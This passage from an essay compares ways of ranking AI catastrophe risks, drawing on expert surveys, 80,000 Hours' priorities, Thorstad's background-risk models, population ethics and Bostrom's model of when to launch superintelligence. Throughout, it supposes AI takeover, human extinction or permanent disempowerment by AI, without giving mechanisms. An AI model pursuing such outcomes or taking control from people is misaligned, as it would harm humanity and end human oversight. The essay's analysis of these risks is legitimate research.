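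Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournament forecasts, which gave a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030. The experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. Some of the gap may come from pessimism, since domain experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than generalist forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. But the tournament's threshold for deaths was also 800 times higher, which could account for a large part of the gap.

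Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. This question did not use the severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power concentration (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Misalignment was again outside the top five. Experts who thought extinction outweighed everything else could choose misalignment here, so the capped scale is probably not the only reason for misalignment's lower rank.

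The five-year limit is another possible reason. An expert could believe that misaligned AI is quite likely to kill everyone in the 2040s and still not list it as a top concern for 2025 to 2030. That belief would also add nothing to misaligned AI's severity score. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because longer forecasts are more speculative. This is reasonable for a guide to present risks, but their ranking therefore leaves out most of the period when people who worry about extinction expect it.

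None of this undermines the survey's main practical conclusion. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compares the probabilities with standards in other industries, where a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would usually count as intolerable. This comparison supports precautions against many AI risks without counting future generations or relying on small probabilities.

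### A ranking that counts the far future

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, publishes a different kind of list. It aims to identify the problems on which an additional person can do the most good, and it gives substantial weight to future generations. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January, the first three entries were power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics.

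The two rankings overlap. Power concentration is second on one and fourth on the other, and engineered pandemics would fall under Saeri and colleagues' category of weapons and cyberattacks, which is tied for the highest mean severity. The rankings differ most clearly on power-seeking AI, which 80,000 Hours ranks first. Its nearest equivalent in the experts' ranking, misalignment, is outside the top five.

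80,000 Hours ranks problems by how large they are, how much additional work would help solve them, and how few people are already working on them. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the numerical version from 2016, in which a problem that scored two points higher than another counted as ten times as promising. Risks from AI ranked first and were rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which ranked last. Readers could change the assumptions in a quiz to get their own ranking.

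A logarithmic scale, on which equal steps mean equal ratios, works well for this purpose. Adding the scores for three factors is equivalent to multiplying the factors, so an analyst can include an enormous future without exceeding the scale. Saeri and colleagues also use levels that rise by large ratios, but they average the levels over possible outcomes, which reduces the influence of the worst outcomes. AI's thousandfold lead over health in developing countries would also survive a much lower estimate of the probability of disaster. If the value of working on AI is proportional to that probability, dividing the estimate by 100 still leaves AI ahead by a factor of 10.

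The robustness of AI's lead depends on the assumptions about size, though, and some of those are moral. Counting only present people would remove most of the lead. The 2016 scores also measure the value of additional work, so they don't show that AI was a thousand times as harmful as disease in poor countries. Part of the gap arose because people were then spending so little on AI risk.

80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's most pressing problems has changed a good deal. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* recounts that in 2009 the organisation was struck by the scale of global poverty, with the poorest people about 20 times worse off than those on the US poverty line. AI and catastrophic pandemics have been at the top since 2016. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) reports that the organisation later merged separate categories into a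 more unified ranking, expanded its coverage of AI, and removed "meta problems" that were hard to compare with the rest.

80,000 Hours calls its ranking a best guess and says there are many reasonable ways to disagree with it. According to the organisation's own description, quoted in the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, staff survey domain experts and general advisers "who share our values", and one person gathers the views and works out the organisation's position. This is a sensible way for an organisation to apply its own values consistently. But if the advisers already agree about future generations, their agreement on the ranking is no evidence that future generations should count so heavily.

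### Is the disagreement about values?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that pessimists and optimists about existential risk from AI disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. This suggests that people who put AI extinction first don't simply care more about the distant future. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. It found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones.

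Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled permanently, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. In the break-even rule, they assign very different values to p but have much less reason to disagree about L.

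Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and about 42% of their value premises were implicit, so the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can also disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of it is worse than a million deaths, which Koçak and colleagues did not test. Their result does suggest that the public argument is mostly about whether extinction is likely at all, and hardly anyone would need to argue about 10^16 future lives if the probability were 10%.

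### Are the probabilities tiny?

The highest recent estimates come from people who work on AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in these fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

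Nobody in that group gave a tiny probability, partly because people who think the risk is one in a million seldom make a career of studying it or get invited to such a summit. The sample shows what a group of specialists believes, so its median can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

The question was also broader than human extinction caused by AI. It did not mention AI, and one respondent said most of their probability of extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means, and some excluded futures in which humans deliberately hand control to AI successors that share their values.

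The survey has no separate figure for extinction, so any estimate derived from it is a guess. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that if AI took over, literal human extinction would be around 25% likely. Applying that to the survey's median of 25% gives about a 6% chance of extinction. This calculation wrongly treats every case in the survey as an AI takeover, but the result would have to fall a long way to become tiny.

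On average, the same respondents did not want to move money towards work on misaligned AI takeover. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their mean answer was −0.14 for that work and +0.78 for work on takeovers by humans using AI. Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to favour more work on misalignment. The averages are hard to interpret because some respondents may have read the question as dividing a fixed budget and others as making a wish list. They fit the earlier distinction between hazards and actions, since a person can think misalignment is the largest danger and also that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

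A broader sample gives lower numbers. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents, asked specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording alone can double the answer. Most of these researchers were experts in building AI and had no particular training in forecasting disasters.

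The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with results published in 2023, is the best-known attempt to include people with a forecasting record. Its participants included superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about world events, and specialists in particular risks. The median specialist put AI extinction by 2100 at about 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which is close to the strict definition and excludes disempowerment.

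These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because the participants made them before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced very quickly. A good record on questions about the next year or two also doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event over 78 years. But the tournament is useful because the participants disagreed so much. Among those who didn't answer exactly zero, as seven people did, the 5th percentile for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%.

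| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No fixed date | Median 5% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
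| Forecasting tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues | At least 800 million deaths from AI | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Experts in the 2026 ranking | Catastrophe from misalignment, including $100 billion losses | 2030 | Mean about 17% |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable because the rows measure different things. The last row's figure is higher than the tournament's 3%, despite covering a much shorter period, because it includes events thousands of times smaller. The top row combines a wide definition with a sample of worried respondents. Only the figures in the two rows on extinction from AI can be used directly in the three-hazard example.

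If only present people count, extinction ranks above the certain harm when its probability exceeds 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 30 times that threshold and implies about 30 million expected deaths. The specialists' median of 3% implies 240 million. Either median would put extinction first without counting future people, and so would the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

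The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated risks over only five years, which makes the comparison between extinction and the hazards they rated closer. If the superforecasters' extinction risk were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it would be about 0.024% in any five years, or 2 million expected deaths. The specialists' estimate would give about 15 million. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each such catastrophe were as bad as 1 million deaths, the expected loss would be 128,000, well below both extinction figures. If it were as bad as 100 million deaths, where Saeri and colleagues suggest a permanent authoritarian regime might belong, the expected loss would be 12.8 million. Extinction would then still rank first, narrowly, on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

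So if we count only present people, the ranking can depend on whether the probability of extinction is 0.38% or 3%, on the period considered, and on how bad the rival catastrophe is. These are ordinary disagreements about moderately small probabilities, so a rule that ignores probabilities below, say, one in a million would not settle them. The rule might still exclude a single project's effect on the risk, which can be far smaller than the risk itself.

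Someone near the bottom of the tournament's range, who gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance by 2100, can rank it above the certain harm only by counting future people. For most respondents to these surveys, counting future people either widens extinction's already large lead or settles a close comparison with another catastrophe.

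## How does the order change if humanity faces other risks later?

Counting future people can put even a very unlikely extinction at the top of the ranking, but those people will exist only if humanity also survives later dangers. If a nuclear war or an engineered virus would probably kill everyone within a few centuries, preventing extinction by AI saves only those few centuries. David Thorstad makes this point in *High risk, low reward* and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He grants for the sake of argument that future people count in full and that expected value is the right guide, but argues that the stakes can still be modest, particularly for people who think humanity is in great danger.

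### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has a value v, which humanity gains only by getting through that century, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, it gains v for this one, has a 1 − r chance of gaining v for the next, a (1 − r)² chance for the one after, and so on. The total is

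v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is therefore worth five centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 1,000.

Now suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the action is worth

f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

If every later century carries the same extinction risk as this one, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but the future being saved is shorter. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century. At 10 billion lives per century that is an enormous gain, but cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level would save only a hundredth of a life.

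Prevention is worth less when the risk is high if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one point is worth a full century when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Thorstad points out that people who argue that the danger is great, hoping to show that prevention matters enormously, may be helping their opponents.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model of people who care about their descendants. A family can make up for its members' deaths by having children, but extinction ends every family. The risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, and a higher risk gives them less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including preventing extinction.

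### The three hazards again

In the three-hazard example, extinction has a probability of one in a million, so nearly all of r is background risk, the chance per century that something else destroys humanity. With 10 billion lives per century and a background risk of 20%, extinction would mean the loss of 50 billion lives, and its expected loss is 50,000 lives. That ranks it last, below the disaster at 200,000 and the certain harm at 1 million. Extinction overtakes the disaster when the background risk falls below 5% and ties with the certain harm at 1%. At 0.01%, its expected loss is 100 times that of the certain harm.

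Future centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them or live better. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. Surviving this century is then worth v / r², and cutting its risk by a fraction f is worth f × v / r. He also tries quadratic growth (v, 4v, 9v and so on). In the example, the expected losses from extinction become:

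| Background risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50,000 | 250,000 | 2.25 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 100 million | 20 billion |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^16 |

If value grows linearly, extinction ties with the certain harm at a background risk of 10% instead of 1%. With quadratic growth, extinction still ranks first at 20%. The order is therefore quite sensitive to growth, although Thorstad is right that none of these expected values is astronomical when the risk is high.

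Growth could also be much faster than in any of these models. In the discussion of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter suggested that value might rise steeply and then level off, perhaps at more than a billion times the present century's. Background risk limits how many centuries humanity can expect to last, but not how many people live in each. If the Solar System could support 10^19 lives per century, as one estimate has it, filling it within 50 centuries would give about 6 × 10^14 expected lives even at a constant risk of 20% per century, nearly 600 times what extinction needs to rank first. Thorstad's argument works much better against futures that take a very long time to arrive, such as settling the galaxy, which light takes roughly 1,000 centuries to cross. At 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting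 another 100 centuries.

Later risks barely change the order for people who think AI extinction is fairly likely, since the deaths of present people are then enough to put extinction first.

Comparisons between actions can be closer. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply that $100 of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With 50 billion lives at stake, that saves an expected 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. With 10^14 lives at stake, it saves 4,000 times as many as bednets.

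### Three alleged mistakes

In the second paper, Thorstad uses this reasoning to correct published figures. The first mistake he alleges is confusing a small cut in the total risk over all future time with a small cut in this century's risk. Bostrom valued cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100 million at 100 million lives, because 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. To save that many lives, an action must raise humanity's chance of surviving all 10 million centuries by 1 in 100 million. If every century is equally dangerous, even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad writes 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk about 100,000 times higher.

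Suppose instead that the action lowers the probability of extinction this century by 1 in 100 million, and that each later century carries a 20% risk. With Bostrom's population of 1 billion, the expected gain is then 50 lives instead of 100 million. But this correction assumes that the danger never passes. If nearly all the risk fell in this century, humanity could expect to last for most of the billion years if it survived, and Bostrom's figure of 100 million would be about right.

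The second alleged mistake is ignoring background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion. In one of their three models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the money also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000.

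Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the spending might still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. It would be far less cost-effective than the best global health charities, which cost around $100 per year of life. The size of the correction depends on the assumed total risk. At 1%, adding background risk leaves the original $18 to $50 unchanged, while limiting the benefit to this century raises it to between $1,800 and $5,000.

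The third assumption Thorstad challenges is that people will fill whatever space they have. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined a population of 10 billion lasting another 500 million years on Earth, which means 5 × 10^16 future lives. But for decades, women in most rich countries have had too few children to replace the population. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. If we count 30 billion future people and the 8 billion alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 38,000 lives, below both rival hazards.

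This correction is hard to rely on because it projects present family sizes over many centuries. The expected number of future people must also account for the chance that the trend reverses. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^16 future people would add 1 trillion expected lives, and the extinction risk would again rank equal to the certain harm. Thorstad grants that the projections could be wrong, and that digital minds designed to multiply might fill the available space much more readily than people would.

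Thorstad also adjusts a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humans start settling the stars in 1,000 years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million: buying 10,000 years of healthy life now, or raising the chance that humanity survives until settlement begins. The second is better if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes that settlers spend 1,000 years filling each planet before moving on to the next star, five light-years away. The threshold then falls to about 0.15% per century, because more of the future's value arrives late and humanity has more time to go extinct first.

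### What if the danger passes?

Most people who call the present risk high don't expect it to stay high. They think humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and that it will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. This view is called the time-of-perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. *High risk, low reward* treats it as the best way to hold both that the present risk is high and that the stakes are astronomical.

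Suppose the risk is r in each of N dangerous centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) / s.

The first term covers the dangerous period and is never more than f × v. The second multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. That value is large if s is small. With a present risk of 20%, two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the danger never passes, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

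Applied to the three-hazard example, with a background risk of 20% during the dangerous period, the model gives these expected losses from extinction:

| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 810,000 | 8 million | 80 million |
| 10 centuries | 180,000 | 1.4 million | 13 million |
| 50 centuries | 50,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |

Extinction ranks above the certain harm only if the danger ends fairly soon and the later risk is well below 1%. If the later risk is 0.01%, the dangerous period can last up to 21 centuries before the order changes. Thorstad compares a long period of danger to having a 20% chance of dying every day for a year. Someone who faced that risk for only a weekend should spend a lot on staying alive, but over a year they would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

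A short dangerous period also removes the odd result that higher risk makes prevention less valuable. One commenter on the forum post calculated that if the danger lasts fewer than 1/r centuries, where r is the risk per century, cutting the risk by a given fraction becomes more valuable as the risk rises. At a risk of one in six, the limit is six centuries.

### Does the hypothesis need to be likely?

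The safe future is so long that even a small chance of it can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone gives a 1.2% chance to the version with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects a 20% risk forever. The average future is then about 100 centuries, or 1 trillion lives, which is enough for extinction to rank equal to the certain harm. Commenters on Thorstad's post cited the economist Martin Weitzman's work on discounting to make a more general point: over long periods, the lowest plausible risk determines most of the average, because futures with higher risks are likely to end early and add little to it.

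In reply, Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance could give astronomical value on many assumptions, but he thinks even that probability needs an argument. A quantity that has recently risen and is still rising seldom falls almost to zero and stays there forever, so without specific evidence he might put the probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion. He also notes that the hypothesis requires a permanent fall in risk. If risk drops but flares up every few centuries, most of the value disappears. A low probability matters even if it doesn't settle the question by itself, because it combines with other doubts, such as whether the future will be good.

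His starting probability seems much too low. Humanity has survived for about 300,000 years, so its natural extinction risk must be small, and any risk near 20% per century must be new. One commenter argued that a temporary rise is no stranger than a permanent one. Another replied that risk might oscillate or change in rare jumps, and either could keep it high for a long time. These possibilities make it uncertain that the dangerous period will be short, but they don't justify odds of a million to one against a short one.

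Survival would also be evidence of safety. A civilisation that lasts another 80 centuries probably did not face a 20% risk in each of them. Applying the same average risk to every century therefore underestimates the chance of a very long future.

However, averaging over different possible worlds can lead us to overestimate the value of prevention. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% per century forever or 0.01% per century forever. The average risk is about 10%, and surviving this century is worth about 5,000 centuries on average. Multiplying these averages suggests that removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 centuries. In fact it is worth a tenth of a century in either world, because only the world with hardly any risk to remove has a long future. The time of perils avoids this problem because the high risk and the long future belong to the same world.

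### Why might the danger pass?

Thorstad examines three explanations that don't involve AI. The first is that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united internationally. A single country captures only part of the benefit of protecting everyone, so unity would increase its incentive to do so. But China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, so their incentive would grow less than sevenfold, and the incentive of a country with 5% would grow at most 20-fold. Both increases are much smaller than the 2,000-fold fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%.

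The second explanation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model divides work between producing goods and producing safety. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while their lives become more worth protecting, so they should move resources into safety and may eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad calls this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. His main doubt is that the model attributes risk to consumption, whereas worries about AI and engineered pandemics concern new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also describes the best use of resources, which countries may not choose because they have an incentive to let others provide global safety. Thorstad has raised a similar difficulty for models in which risk declines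 gradually, which need an explanation of why it would decline while the technology that causes it advances.

The third explanation is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine able to control all life on Earth would probably also be able to reach colonists on Mars. Colonies might protect better against an accidental release from a laboratory, or a pandemic that people notice before it spreads to other planets.

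Thorstad's judgement of the hypothesis has softened slightly, from "probably false" in an early version of the first paper (Thorstad 2022) to the view in the later version that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Both versions set aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, because settling that would take a separate investigation.

### Could AI bring the fall?

That possibility matters most for a ranking of AI hazards. Commenters on the forum post offered several reasons to expect it. An AI that acted in humanity's interests could detect new viruses early, block attacks by other AI systems and enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for as long as it lasted. Copies of the same system could preserve a policy much longer than any human government could. And a superhuman AI able to kill people on every planet could presumably protect them there if it acted in their interests.

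The danger from AI may also come only once. If the first superhuman AI leaves humanity alive, any later one that tries to kill everyone will face an opponent with a head start. Surviving the first would then remove much of the later risk from AI, whereas a country that avoids one nuclear war can still be destroyed in the next.

This argument is stronger than the other three because it gives a mechanism that could reduce many risks together. But it depends on the AI doing much more than sparing humanity. One commenter pointed out that an AI that didn't kill everyone could still fail to keep good values for millions of years, or to cooperate with AIs in distant colonies that had developed different values. An AI powerful enough to keep every government and company from causing a catastrophe would also have the kind of control that people fear when they rank power concentration as a hazard,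 so it might prevent extinction but permanently disempower humanity.

If safe AI would end the time of perils, the same reasoning also ranks AI above other extinction risks of equal probability. Preventing an AI catastrophe may then lead directly to the long future, while preventing an extinction-level pandemic leaves humanity still facing AI. In the constant-value model, with a 20% risk in this century and the next and 0.01% per century thereafter, surviving this century is worth 8,000 centuries and surviving the next is worth 10,000. The difference is modest when the dangerous period lasts only two centuries, but it grows with each further danger that remains.

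### Would survival mostly lead to modest futures?

Vasco Grilo disputes the assumption that preventing extinction proportionally raises the chance of a vast future. He argues that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 might be to postpone it to 2026. Most of the probability removed from immediate extinction would then go to futures only slightly better, and almost none to those with 10^50 people. He adds that the measured effects of ordinary interventions, such as health programmes, fade within decades or centuries, so he expects effects on astronomically valuable futures to be negligible too.

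One reply is that the chance of reaching a distant year is the product of the chances of surviving each year until then. Raising this year's chance by 1% raises the product by 1%, unless a later year's chance falls. For the effect on the far future to vanish, preventing extinction now would have to make extinction correspondingly more likely later. Grilo accepts this implication. He thinks shifting probability to a far more valuable future is much harder than shifting it to a similar one, but he doesn't think people would become worse at prevention.

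Another critic compared extinction with the dangers of childbirth. Birth takes up a tiny part of a life, but a doctor who saves a baby usually adds decades, because the baby then faces the ordinary risks of childhood rather than the same danger the next day. Grilo answered that the gap between one year and an astronomical future is vastly greater than the gap between a birth and a lifetime. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the later chances of survival should fall.

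His objection is persuasive when an action only delays a danger. If a company postpones the release of a lethal AI by a year and changes nothing else, people gain a year. The objection is much less persuasive when the action removes the danger, for example by fixing the fault that would have made the AI lethal.

Even if preventing extinction usually leads to a modest future, a small chance of a very long one can determine the ranking. Suppose preventing the one-in-a-million extinction usually leads to a future with 10 billion lives, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to one with 10^16. The long future then contributes 1 trillion expected lives, which makes extinction's expected loss just over 1 million lives, slightly more than the certain harm. If the chance is 1 in a million instead, the two kinds of future contribute 10 billion expected lives each, and extinction's expected loss is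 only about 20,000 lives.

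## How does the order change with whose lives count and what follows extinction?

Thorstad accepts that future people count in full and argues only that there may be fewer of them than Bostrom supposed. Many people would reject the premise that future people count in full. If someone who never exists has lost nothing, or if later lives count for less than earlier ones, extinction can drop from first place even without background risk. Its rank also depends on what the future would contain. A long future might contain more suffering than happiness, and an AI that killed everyone might go on to have a valuable existence of its own.

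### Three ways to count the loss

The total view in population ethics ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, no matter who has it or when. It therefore counts a good life that never starts as a loss, and extinction prevents a great many such lives. Person-affecting views leave those lives out. A third option is to discount future lives, so that each one counts for less the later it begins.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now, or about 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Suppose that 100 million people a year would be born if humanity survived, which is 10 billion per century. Their discounted total is

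100 million / ρ,

where ρ is the annual rate. At 1% this comes to 10 billion lives, and at 3% to 3.3 billion, even if humanity would have lasted forever. Adding the 8 billion people alive now gives the loss from extinction. In the three-hazard example, where extinction has a one-in-a-million chance, the results are:

| How lives count | Loss from extinction | Expected loss | Break-even probability against the certain harm | Rank of extinction |
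|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, 10^16 future lives | 10^16 | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | First |
| Discounted at 0.01% a year | 1.008 trillion | 1,008,000 | 1 in 1,008,000 | First, narrowly |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 108 billion | 108,000 | 1 in 108,000 | Last |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 billion | 11,300 | 1 in 11,300 | Last |
| Person-affecting, people alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Last |

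The tie comes at a discount rate of about 0.01% a year. A constant discount rate reduces the value of the future in the same way as a constant risk of later extinction, so this roughly matches the tie at a background risk of 1% per century. Government rates are far higher. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies use 2%, 3% or 7%, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. The return on money is a good reason to discount costs, but a poor reason to value the life of a child born in 2500 at less than a millionth of a life today. Someone who wants to put present people first would do better to hold a person-affecting view openly than to discount future lives.

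Person-affecting views differ on which people count. Lewis (2018) points out in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that counting only people alive now gives a short time horizon, because they gradually die and their replacements hardly count. Suppose extinction would come in 90 years, when 80 million of today's 8 billion people were still alive. On this narrow view, the loss would be 80 million lives, and the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80. Counting everyone alive at the time would put the loss at perhaps 10 billion. So two people with the same narrow view can rank AI extinction very differently if one expects dangerous AI in ten years and the other in ninety. The wider view has its own difficulty, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, so it is hard to say who would exist whatever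 we did.

Another common position is the Asymmetry, which Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. A simple version of this view can imply that extinction is a benefit. If good future lives have no value, and each bad one counts as heavily as a present death, then 8 billion bad lives are enough to outweigh the deaths of everyone alive. Among 10^16 future people, that is fewer than one in a million. A defender of the Asymmetry could let good lives offset bad ones, though Thomas finds many difficulties in fitting the view into a complete theory that also handles uncertainty.

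Possible people might also count for something, but less than existing people. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that critics who see nothing wrong in failing to create future people often assume that such people's claims on us would have to equal those of existing people. They use Parfit's work to show that the claims need not be equal. But even weak claims can put extinction first in the ranking, since 10^16 future lives need only a ten-thousandth of their full weight to do so. A person-affecting view therefore keeps extinction out of first place only if it gives possible people almost no weight.

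Some losses from extinction have nothing to do with the number of lives. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) discusses the end of art and science, the abandonment of projects such as a complete theory of the universe, and the disappearance of what may be the universe's only moral agents. Torres calls views that count such losses "further-loss views". On the rival "equivalence views", extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, so there would be nothing bad about everyone freely choosing not to have children. But a further loss need not be astronomically large. Someone who thinks the end of art and science would be as bad as another 8 billion deaths has a break-even probability of 1 in 16,000, and would still rank the one-in-a-million extinction last.

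### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence

Counting only existing people shrinks the loss from extinction, but it also makes delay a substantial harm, because people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this implies for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

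He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

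Even a 90% chance of extinction would leave an average of 140 years, more than three times what people could otherwise expect.

The threshold depends on the size of the gain. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would fall to 33%. Bostrom's general condition also allows for quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding qualities of life. If life afterwards were twice as good, even the gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 67%.

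These figures compare launching now with never launching. Developers could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, so Bostrom builds a second model that weighs the fall in risk against the deaths that occur during the wait. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in this model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Reaching that level takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, but eight months if it starts at 20%.

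Those waits look too short. The model turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes 11 years from a starting risk of 20%. The best wait within his framework is probably in between, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

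Discounting also lowers the risk worth taking in the model, because most of the extra years are far away while the danger is immediate. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97% to 44%. That limit is about 76% for someone who expects to live ten more years and 31% for someone who expects 70, so the old and the young have different interests. The effect of discounting can reverse if life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner.

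Bostrom explicitly sets aside future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. He says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could move development into military projects or become a permanent ban. Effective anti-ageing medicine from some other source would be a reason to wait considerably longer. He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

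### Häggström's objections

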